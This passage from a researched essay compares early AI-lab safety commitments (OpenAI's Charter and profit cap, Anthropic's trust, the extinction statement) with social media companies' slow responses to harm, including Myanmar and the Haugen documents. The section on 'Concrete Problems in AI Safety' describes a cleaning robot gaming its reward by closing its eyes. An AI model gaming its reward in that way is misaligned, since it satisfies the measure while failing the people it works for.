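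Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", but in February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He feared that one company would control a very powerful technology, which is a different risk from the technology escaping everyone's control. A rival laboratory might help with the first risk but could easily make the second worse.

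### The argument over control in 2017

A nonprofit could not easily pay for the computers OpenAI needed. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially, though he thought it could build AGI for under $10 billion in hardware. The founders took safety seriously, but some of them thought they could solve parts of it quickly. In the same message, Sutskever promised that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples" by the end of August. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system, and researchers were still working on them years later.

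That month, Brockman sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018 and then to a government project, with two question marks for the date. Negotiations with Musk over the new company soon stalled over who would control it. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI, noted after talking to Brockman and Sutskever that they would insist on "an ironclad agreement" against any one person having absolute control of AGI. The two men then emailed Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News's *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They also had doubts about Altman and asked whether "political goals" lay behind his wish to be chief executive.

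These emails are stronger evidence of belief than a blog post because Brockman and Sutskever risked losing Musk, OpenAI's most famous backer, and his money over a point of principle. However, they would also have given up power to him if they had given in. Musk left the board in February 2018.

In a private journal entry from November 2017, Brockman acknowledged that the founders couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they planned to become a benefit corporation months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls this the most damaging evidence against the company at the 2026 trial. OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit. After two hours' deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did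 not settle whether the founders had broken a promise.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five co-authors, including Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman of OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They thought talk of superintelligence tended to become speculative, and that researchers could make progress without it.

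"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its main example to illustrate five research problems. The first was side effects, such as knocking over a vase because nobody had told the robot that vases matter. The second was gaming the reward. If its designers rewarded the robot for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. The third was supervision when human attention is scarce, because the robot might have too few chances to check with a person what counts as rubbish. The fourth was safe exploration, because the robot might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. The fifth was coping with conditions unlike those in training, because what the robot had learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

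"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) set out a research agenda but no rules for companies. It turned the concern into problems that ordinary engineers could work on. They could test whether a system cheats on its reward, and the same flaw may be what would lead a more capable system to cause extinction, which can't be tested directly. The paper was a decent partial answer to Legg's question in 2011 about how anyone could make safe something they did not understand. Amodei joined OpenAI that summer.

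### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI made its most demanding promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. OpenAI warned of a race towards AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared humanity's values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

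In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with a rival and help it win if the rival shared the right values and was close enough to building AGI. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival met those conditions, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. The most likely candidate at the time was DeepMind, which Musk and Altman had set out to beat because they did not want Google to build AGI first. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge" itself, because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This gave the founders a reason to stay in the race, and they had to act on it every day. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 leave the promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

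In its Charter, OpenAI also said publicly what Sutskever had told Musk two years earlier, that it expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew. It acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth that size because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam.

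OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after looking for misuse and finding no strong evidence of it. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built and released a copy using about $50,000 worth of computing. Some researchers accused OpenAI of chasing publicity. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented much harm, because the feared misuse didn't appear on a scale that people noticed after the full release either.

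GPT-2 is still the best early example of a founder's warning that changed what a company did, though I wouldn't call the outcome a success or a failure from one case. OpenAI gave up nine months in which others could have used and admired its best model. The harm it had in mind was the kind that Facebook and Twitter were already dealing with in 2019, rather than extinction, so OpenAI had something definite to look for.

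### OpenAI's profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. Under the original design, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, whose duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

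The design also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. If one of them invested $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The cap mainly addressed who should own the proceeds if AGI made a company extremely rich. It did little for safety before then, since an investor who hopes to make 100 times their money has much the same reason to hurry as one who hopes to make 200 times. The voting rule did more for safety, because directors with no shares could in theory stop a profitable release without losing money themselves, though they would still depend on investors to pay for the next round of computers.

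Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2016 it had offered the nonprofit cheap computing if OpenAI would help "evangelize" Microsoft's products, and Musk replied that the terms made him "feel nauseous". Altman got Microsoft to drop them. The founders had then wanted either side to be able to walk away at any time, which became harder once they needed billions. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter's promise and the cap on returns as ways of keeping the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI replaced the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

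### Anthropic and its trust

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Mallaby describes them as a splinter group who thought OpenAI was not safe enough. Resigning from a leading laboratory is stronger evidence of concern than signing a letter because it means giving up more, although the new company also gave them control and, eventually, a great deal of money.

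In their first public announcement, in May 2021, Anthropic's founders said they had raised $124 million to make AI systems more reliable, and described existing ones as "unpredictable, unreliable, and opaque". The company was much blunter in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that the results could be catastrophic, either because the systems pursued dangerous goals or because rapid change disrupted society.

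In the same essay, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and had kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. We have only Anthropic's word for its motive, and a young company may have had other reasons to wait. But by waiting it probably gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market, and I can't find a comparable sacrifice by a social media founder before 2015.

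Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, and its founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence who its directors were. They wrote an early version into the company's investment documents in 2021 and published the finished design in September 2023. The Trust's five trustees had backgrounds in AI safety, national security and charitable work, and none could own a stake in Anthropic. The Trust held a special class of share whose only real use was to elect directors. At first it could choose one of the five directors, but that number would rise to three, a majority, as time passed and the company raised more money.

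The trustees were to choose their own successors, so investors couldn't pack the Trust. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's reason was that the design was an experiment and might go wrong. That is sensible, but it also means that enough shareholders acting together could remove the Trust's check on them.

OpenAI's structure was stricter on paper, because its nonprofit had full control from the first day and had to put the mission first. Anthropic's Trust gained its power in stages, and the directors it chose had to balance several interests. But Anthropic's investors knew in advance exactly what the Trust could do to them, which might make them less likely to revolt when it used that power. Both companies' founders gave the power to protect the public to a few people whom the public did not choose.

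Mallaby sees a pattern he calls "a competitive safety thing", in which OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind and Anthropic's founders wanted to be safer than OpenAI. Both groups were probably sincere, but each added a well-funded competitor to the race that OpenAI had named in its Charter as the main danger.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", as it should pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks.

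The sentence named the gravest possible harm but proposed no rule, which is partly why so many people could sign it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published a letter asking all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign that letter, but Musk did, in the same month he incorporated xAI.

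In fairness, they had a reason to be wary of signing up to a pause, which might have given the lead to any laboratories that ignored it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that month in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They proposed an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy, and Altman had just asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. Musk signed the call for a pause and still started another laboratory.

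Altman's position had hardly changed since his first email to Musk in 2015. He said that AI might kill everyone, that nobody could stop its development, and that careful people should therefore build it, preferably under government supervision. His consistency is good evidence that he believed this. But on this view the danger is never a reason to stop building AI, so we can infer little from it about how cautious his company would be.

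### The people who played the risk down

Many people who ran AI laboratories in these years gave no such warnings. Zuckerberg had set up a large laboratory at Facebook in 2013. In early 2016, according to a New York Times journalist whose message is among the Musk emails, he called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". He thought an AI disaster was much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. In July 2017 he called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

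Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, made a more careful case in a 2019 Scientific American article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have both because they evolved as social primates competing for rank, and a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in.

This is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but a weaker one to Altman's blog post, in which the machine has no wish to dominate anyone and only needs resources for some other task. LeCun replied to such arguments that engineers would set a machine's goals and correct them as they went along. The disagreement is largely about whether engineers will get enough chances to notice their mistakes while they are still small. Amodei's example of a cleaning robot is a reason to expect some mistakes, but it doesn't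 show how many would be fatal.

Google's leaders were divided over the dangers of AI. Co-founder Larry Page admired Hassabis's work and bought DeepMind. According to Musk, Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of possible digital minds, though Page hasn't given his own account in any detail. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, co-wrote a Fortune article headlined *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*. By May 2023, after leaving the company, he was describing AI as an existential risk. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took a middle position. He told an American television audience in April 2023 that the technology could be very harmful if companies deployed it wrongly, and that this kept him up at night.

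Microsoft's leaders disagreed too. Bill Gates, its co-founder, said in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people weren't. The same month Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, told the BBC that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote in 2016 that debating whether machines were good or evil was less useful than debating the values of the people who made them. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, he said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". That May the company's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said that governments shouldn't regulate AI until they saw meaningful harm, which is roughly how they had treated social media. Horvitz and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott,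 signed the extinction statement at the end of the month, but Zuckerberg and LeCun did not.

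## 2016 to 2020: the platforms begin to acknowledge harm

Between 2016 and 2020 the social media companies stopped denying that their services had played a part in serious harm and spent heavily on preventing it. In their apologies, they talked mostly about what bad actors had posted and much less about the software that determined who saw it.

### From "a pretty crazy idea" to an apology

Two days after Donald Trump won the November 2016 presidential election, an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg about false stories on Facebook. According to the transcript published by Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Zuckerberg replied that such stories made up a very small part of what people saw. He said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that they had influenced the election "in any way". He also thought that assuming hoaxes had fooled Trump's voters showed little empathy for them.

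Zuckerberg had a point about the voters. His argument from small numbers is the one Dick Costolo had used about tweets during the London riots, and it is weak for the same reason. Nobody has shown that false stories decided the election, so Zuckerberg may well have been right about the result, but he had ruled out any influence.

In December 2016, before Zuckerberg took back the remark, Facebook began sending disputed stories to outside fact-checkers and showing people less of anything the checkers rated false. He retracted the remark on 27 September 2017, three weeks after the company disclosed that a Russian group had bought about $100,000 of advertising. By then it was also known that President Obama had warned him about the issue. "Calling that crazy was dismissive and I regret it," Zuckerberg wrote, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg explains post-election comments he now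 'regrets'* (2017). He regretted his tone but kept most of his argument, maintaining in the same post that Facebook's broader effects, such as helping people to vote, had mattered far more. That weekend he asked forgiveness "for the ways my work was used to divide people", Rappler reported.

Facebook had already changed its mission in June 2017, from "make the world more open and connected" to "bring the world closer together", as SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg sets new mission for Facebook* (2017) reported. In a CNN interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Has a New Mission*, Zuckerberg said the company used to think its work would make "a lot of the things in the world better by themselves". That admission was a bigger concession than the apologies, because the original case for openness depended on that belief.

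Zuckerberg's remedy was to build more community. *Mark Zuckerberg’s New Facebook Mission* (Huddleston, 2017) describes new tools to help people who ran Facebook Groups increase engagement. Yet Amnesty International's *Facebook’s systems promoted violence against Rohingya; Meta owes reparations* quotes Facebook's own researchers as writing in 2016, about extremism, that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". Those systems included the ones that suggested groups to join.

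The fullest apology followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 300,000 people had installed Aleksandr Kogan's quiz, which gave him information about tens of millions of their friends. In April 2018 Zuckerberg (2018), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, told the Senate that Facebook "didn't take a broad enough view of our responsibility". He called this his own mistake and said it extended to false news, foreign interference and hate speech as well as privacy. He estimated that posts from a Russian propaganda agency might have appeared in the feeds of 126 million people, whether or not they read them. He also disclosed that in the summer of 2016, months before the "crazy idea" remark, Facebook's security team had closed accounts linked to Russian military intelligence. The accounts' operators had used fake personas to pass stolen documents to journalists.

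Zuckerberg did not suggest anywhere in this written testimony that Facebook's ranking had made any of these harms worse. He did promise to spend money, and warned that spending on security would "significantly impact our profitability". Facebook's shares fell by about 19% in a day that July, after it forecast slower growth and higher costs. But its profit for 2018 was about $22 billion, up from $16 billion the year before, so the company could easily afford the extra spending.

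### Myanmar

In 2012 about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population, partly because mobile phone companies let customers use it without paying for data. In *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, Stecklow (2018) reconstructed for Reuters what the company had heard during those years.

Myanmar also had a persecuted and mostly Muslim minority, the Rohingya, whom the state had largely stripped of citizenship. In June 2012 at least 80 people died in riots, and attacks on the Rohingya appeared on Facebook, including a page called the "Kalar Beheading Gang" ("kalar" is a slur). That November Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a local technology nonprofit, raised hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy at a conference in Azerbaijan. A year later Aela Callan, a documentary film-maker,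 raised the problem with Elliott Schrage, a Facebook vice president, at the company's headquarters. Schrage put her in touch with Internet.org, Facebook's project to bring more people online. In WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*, Callan recalls that the company saw "a connectivity opportunity rather than a big pressing problem".

In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman set off riots in Mandalay, and two men died. Activists had tried to alert Facebook beforehand through a private group that included some of its employees, but got no reply. When the government blocked Facebook, Matt Schissler, a researcher in Yangon, asked a contact at the company about it and got an immediate reply. Facebook promised to speed up the translation of its rules into Burmese, but it took another 14 months.

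The warnings became more specific. In March 2015 Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about anti-Muslim violence. Over lunch an employee asked whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and Schissler said that was a real possibility. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, told staff there that Facebook might play the part that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Stecklow reports that Madden left thinking they would act. Igoe reports in *As hate speech spread in Myanmar* that even a US ambassador to Myanmar could not get a meeting with the company.

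Facebook had almost nobody who could read posts in Burmese. In 2014 it had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin, and by 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million users in Myanmar. A former reviewer in Manila told Stecklow that when staff there came across hate speech in a language they didn't understand, they would say so and leave Facebook to solve the problem. Software couldn't make up for the shortage of reviewers, because it had trouble with the way many computers rendered Burmese script. Facebook's translation tool rendered a call to kill every "kalar" in the country as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

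More reviewers would have solved only part of the problem, because Facebook's ranking software was helping the posts to spread. In 2014 the company supported a set of "flower speech" stickers, which users could attach to hateful posts in protest. The software counted each sticker as a sign that people liked the post and showed it to more people, as Schissler explains in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, which let publishers earn advertising money from stories that people read inside Facebook. In 2015 legitimate news organisations had run six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there, but by 2018 they ran none. Clickbait sites had replaced them, and some of the sites' owners had no political motive and published stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques because such stories paid well.

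On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts in Myanmar, and the army responded with mass killings and sexual violence. About 700,000 Rohingya fled the country. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the chair of a UN fact-finding mission, said social media had played a "determining role", Time reported.

The United Nations mission was more careful in its written findings later that year. It concluded that there was enough information to justify prosecuting senior army officers for genocide. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response as "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. But it left open how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not give it figures for Myanmar. According to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018),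 Facebook repeatedly rebuffed the investigators when they reported threats against a human rights worker.

Facebook admitted its failings in stages. In April 2018 Zuckerberg told Vox that Facebook's systems had detected inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local groups wrote back, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and he apologised. In August Mia Garlick, Facebook's regional policy director, told Stecklow that "we were too slow to respond". On 27 August, the day the UN mission announced its findings, Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief along with pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed, CyberScoop reported. Some of the pages had posed as independent news while promoting the army's message.

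Facebook had also paid BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights, to assess the platform's effect on Myanmar. Warofka (2018) announced the result for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* on 5 November, the day before the US midterm elections. Warofka wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

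BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) is gentler. BSR accepted that people had used Facebook to spread hate and cause harm, and that posts "have been linked to offline violence", but considered the relationship between posts and violence "not fully understood". It emphasized Myanmar's weak laws and inexperienced users, and its scope did not include judging how well Facebook enforced its rules. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report "anodyne" and disputed press accounts that described it as a mea culpa.

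Amnesty International cites other critics who made the more important objection that BSR had not accounted for Facebook's ranking software, although BSR did recommend research into how hate speech spread. In 2020 Facebook's staff investigated a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk the company had banned two years earlier, and found that over 70% of its views had come from Facebook automatically playing it after other videos. Amnesty International's *Submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) accuses the company of still playing down its algorithms' role.

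### Rules, reports and YouTube's recommendations

During 2018 Facebook rebuilt much of its moderation. In April it published the detailed rules its reviewers applied, so outsiders could argue about whether it had followed them, and began letting users appeal the removal of individual posts. It planned to increase its security and review staff from 15,000 to more than 20,000 by the end of the year. By November it had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, or about one for every 200,000 users there. It also began publishing regular reports on how much hate speech, graphic violence and other prohibited material it had dealt with.

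In the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar, and Warofka reported that the company had found 63% of them itself before users complained, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That was real progress, but the percentage covers only the hate speech Facebook acted on. If people posted 10,000 hateful comments and the company removed 200, having found 126 of them itself, it could report 63% while 9,800 comments stayed up. According to an internal document from July 2019, quoted in The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022), Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech across its platform.

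YouTube tried changing what its software promoted. Since 2012 it had designed its recommendations to increase the time people spent watching. In February 2018 Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argued publicly that this favoured conspiracy theories. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as promotions for fake miracle cures. It had people rate sample videos against written guidelines, then trained software on their ratings to identify such videos. YouTube left the videos up, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing.

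YouTube said that by the end of 2019, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders could not check this, because only YouTube knew which videos it had classed as borderline. If the figure is roughly right, the company had greatly reduced a harm without deleting anything, and could probably have done so years earlier.

### The Oversight Board

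In the Vox interview of April 2018, Zuckerberg also suggested an independent court for disputes about posts. Facebook published a charter for the Oversight Board in September 2019, put $130 million into a trust to pay for it, and announced the first 20 members in May 2020. They included a former prime minister of Denmark and a former editor of the Guardian.

A user who has exhausted Facebook's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to hear a case, and Facebook can refer cases too. The Board chooses a few, and a panel checks Facebook's decision against the company's rules and stated values and against international human rights standards. Facebook must carry out the ruling on the post unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules, which Facebook must reply to publicly but does not have to adopt.

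The Board's members have more independence than most company advisers. Facebook picked the four co-chairs and helped them choose the others, but it can't dismiss members for ruling against it, and the trust pays them. Their subject matter was narrow, though. They had no power over how News Feed ranked posts, and when the Board began accepting cases in October 2020, users could appeal only against removals. A Rohingya refugee who wanted Facebook to take down a threat could not have brought a case until April 2021, when the Board extended appeals to posts that Facebook had left up.

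In its first rulings, in January 2021, the Board overturned four of the five Facebook decisions it reviewed. One of the four concerned a post from Myanmar suggesting that there was something wrong with Muslims' mindset. Facebook had removed it as hate speech, but the Board found it offensive rather than hateful in context and ordered the company to restore it. So the Board was willing to disagree with Facebook even on a subject where the company had good reason to be nervous. But users flagged so many posts every day that five rulings could matter only if the company applied them much more widely.

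### Ranking by "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made its largest change to ranking in the name of wellbeing. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that product teams would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook Is Making a Change Zuckerberg Says Will Decrease Engagement*. He cited research suggesting that people felt better after using social media to connect with those they cared about. News Feed would show more posts from friends and family, and fewer from businesses and news organisations.

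Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and some evidence suggests he was willing to accept this. The company had just cut back on viral videos, which reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day, Inverse reported. That is about two minutes for each daily user. But internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, also describe a commercial motive. People commented and shared less during 2017, and Facebook wanted to reverse the decline.

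Facebook had no direct measure of whether an interaction was meaningful, so it gave each kind of interaction points. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face five, and a substantial comment 30. Before the company adjusted for how close the people involved were, a photograph with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with ten likes and ten long, furious comments would score 310. In 2016, Dario Amodei and his co-authors had used the example of a cleaning robot to warn that a system can score well on a substitute measure without achieving the intended goal.

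In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new system rewarded divisive posts. Facebook's own staff wrote that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and in 2019 they found that posts attracting angry-face reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they published because of the new ranking. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

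Facebook staff proposed removing the extra weight that the company's software gave to posts it predicted people would reshare in long chains. The company did this for political and health posts in the spring of 2020. When the team suggested going further, a manager recorded Zuckerberg's condition that the change must not greatly reduce "meaningful social interactions", the measure that was causing the problem. That September the company cut the weight its software gave to angry-face reactions to zero.

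Zuckerberg may have been sincere about wellbeing, but after his company turned it into a score, staff who worried about the effects had to show that a safer feed would not lower the score.

### How long the companies took

The table gives calendar years. The bracketed figure after a warning is the number of years since the product came into use, and the other bracketed figures are years since the warning. A structural response is a lasting change to staff, rules or software meant to address the harm.

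| Harm | In use | First credible warning | Public admission | First structural response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps taking friends' data (Facebook) | 2007 | 2011 (4) | 2018 (7) | 2014 (3) |
| False news and election interference (Facebook) | 2006 | 2016 (10) | 2017 (1) | 2016 (under 1) |
| Incitement in Myanmar (Facebook) | 2011 | 2012 (1) | 2018 (6) | 2018 (6) |
| Harmful recommendations (YouTube) | 2012 | 2018 (6) | 2019 (1) | 2019 (1) |
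| Divisive posts favoured by the 2018 ranking (Facebook) | 2018 | 2018 (under 1) | None by 2020 | 2020 (2) |

Some of these dates are debatable. Privacy groups had complained about Facebook before the Federal Trade Commission announced its charges in 2011, and Eli Pariser's book that year was an early general warning about personalised feeds. Facebook's Burmese rules of 2015 were a response of sorts, but they hardly count as a structural response because Facebook had about four people to enforce them.

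In three of the five cases, the companies changed something before they publicly admitted the harm, or without admitting it at all, so the lack of an apology is weak evidence that a company is doing nothing. The clearest warnings also did not get the quickest response. At Facebook's headquarters, Schissler and Madden had described the danger in Myanmar more than two years before the killings. The complaints about false news in 2016 were new and partly speculative, but they came from American journalists and politicians, who could damage the company's reputation at home, and Facebook brought in fact-checkers within about a month.

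## 2021 to 2026: internal research, court cases and a retreat from moderation

By 2021 Facebook had a large research staff studying how its products affected people, so it could no longer blame its problems on ignorance. Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on misinformation, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving that May. In September The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October, and Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month.

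### What Meta's staff found about teenagers

The most quoted line in the documents came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The line was based on a survey that asked Instagram users which problems on a list, such as loneliness or anxiety, they had experienced. Those who named a problem were then asked whether Instagram made it better or worse, or made no difference. Of the teenage girls who named body image, about 32% said Instagram made it worse and 22% said better.

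Anya Kamenetz reported for NPR in *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens and mental health* (2021) that only about 150 girls had answered that question. The famous line rests on roughly 48 of them. Even if the 150 were a random sample of girls with body image problems, the true share could be between about 25% and 40%. The slide also left out that the researchers had put the question only to girls who already had body image problems.

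A second study combined interviews with 40 teenagers and a survey of about 2,500 more in Britain and the United States. One in five respondents said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British teenagers and 6% of the Americans said the thoughts had started on Instagram. According to Kamenetz, those two percentages represented 16 people in total.

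Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the newspaper had misread the work. For every one of the 12 problems except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The company then published two of the slide decks with notes saying that the methods could not show cause and effect. That is correct, but it applies to the 11 reassuring answers as much as to the worrying one. The company could also easily have surveyed 15,000 girls if it didn't trust a survey of 150.

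Instagram ran a much larger survey in 2021, asking about 238,000 users what had happened to them in the previous seven days. People can answer that more reliably than a question about what caused their anxiety. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances that week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed the main results to Mark Zuckerberg on the day Haugen testified. Béjar later told the Senate that he got no reply.

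According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, Meta had also run an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta ended the project without publishing it. One employee worried that keeping quiet would look like the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped because the method was flawed, and its staff had argued that bad press had influenced the participants' answers.

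That objection has some merit, because participants know they have quit Facebook, and people who expect to feel better often say they do. But similar published academic experiments had the same problem and produced results in the same direction. The filings come from school districts that were suing Meta. Their lawyers naturally picked the worst quotations, so the filings are better evidence that staff had these worries than of how common the worries were.

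Sometimes the evidence reached Zuckerberg and he decided not to act on it. Massachusetts alleged in a 2023 complaint that Instagram had temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and staff wanted to make the ban permanent. In April 2020 Zuckerberg refused, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president, replied that she would support his decision but thought it was wrong given the risks. Zuckerberg may have been right that there was little data on the filters, but he wanted proof of harm before removing a feature that the company had launched without proof that it was safe.

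### What they found about ranking

Haugen's documents also covered the software that chooses what people see, including staff complaints about the 2018 ranking change. In July 2019 a researcher opened a test account for "Carol Smith", an imaginary conservative mother in North Carolina who liked Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers, NBC News reported. Because this was a single test account, it doesn't show how often the software made such recommendations.

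Other internal research gave less support to the company's critics. In early 2018 a researcher turned off News Feed's ranking for 0.05% of users. Those users hid 50% more posts than usual, which suggests that they liked the unranked feed less. This gave staff some reason to doubt the popular remedy of showing posts in chronological order.

The documents also revealed XCheck, a programme that applied the rules more leniently to 5.8 million prominent users in 2020. Facebook had told its Oversight Board that the system affected only "a small number of decisions". The Board said in October 2021 that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Even an outside body with independent members depends on what the company chooses to tell it.

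### Twitter's new owner and Meta's new rules

As this evidence accumulated, the platforms dismantled part of the moderation they had built after 2016. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees within days. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety staff had fallen from 4,062 to 2,849 by May 2023. The number of engineers working on safety fell from 279 to 55, which probably mattered more, since moderation at that scale depends on software.

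Daniel Hickey and colleagues found in *X under Musk's leadership* (2025) that the weekly rate of English-language posts containing hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and stayed higher until at least June 2023. They couldn't separate the effect of the staff cuts from that of other changes, such as Musk restoring banned accounts or new users arriving because they liked the new policy.

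Musk had warned about AI for years, but his strong fear of that technology did not make him cautious about social media. The change at Twitter also cost him money, and in July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Accepting a loss for a belief is usually taken as a sign of sincerity, so this suggests that he meant what he said about free speech. A sincere belief can evidently lead a founder to remove safeguards as well as add them.

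Outside researchers lost access to company data too. Belli, formerly of Twitter, recalls that companies began opening internal data to researchers around 2017. The companies could withdraw that access at any time. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising in 2021. In 2023 Twitter ended free academic access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to some of this data, and in December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The United States has no equivalent law.

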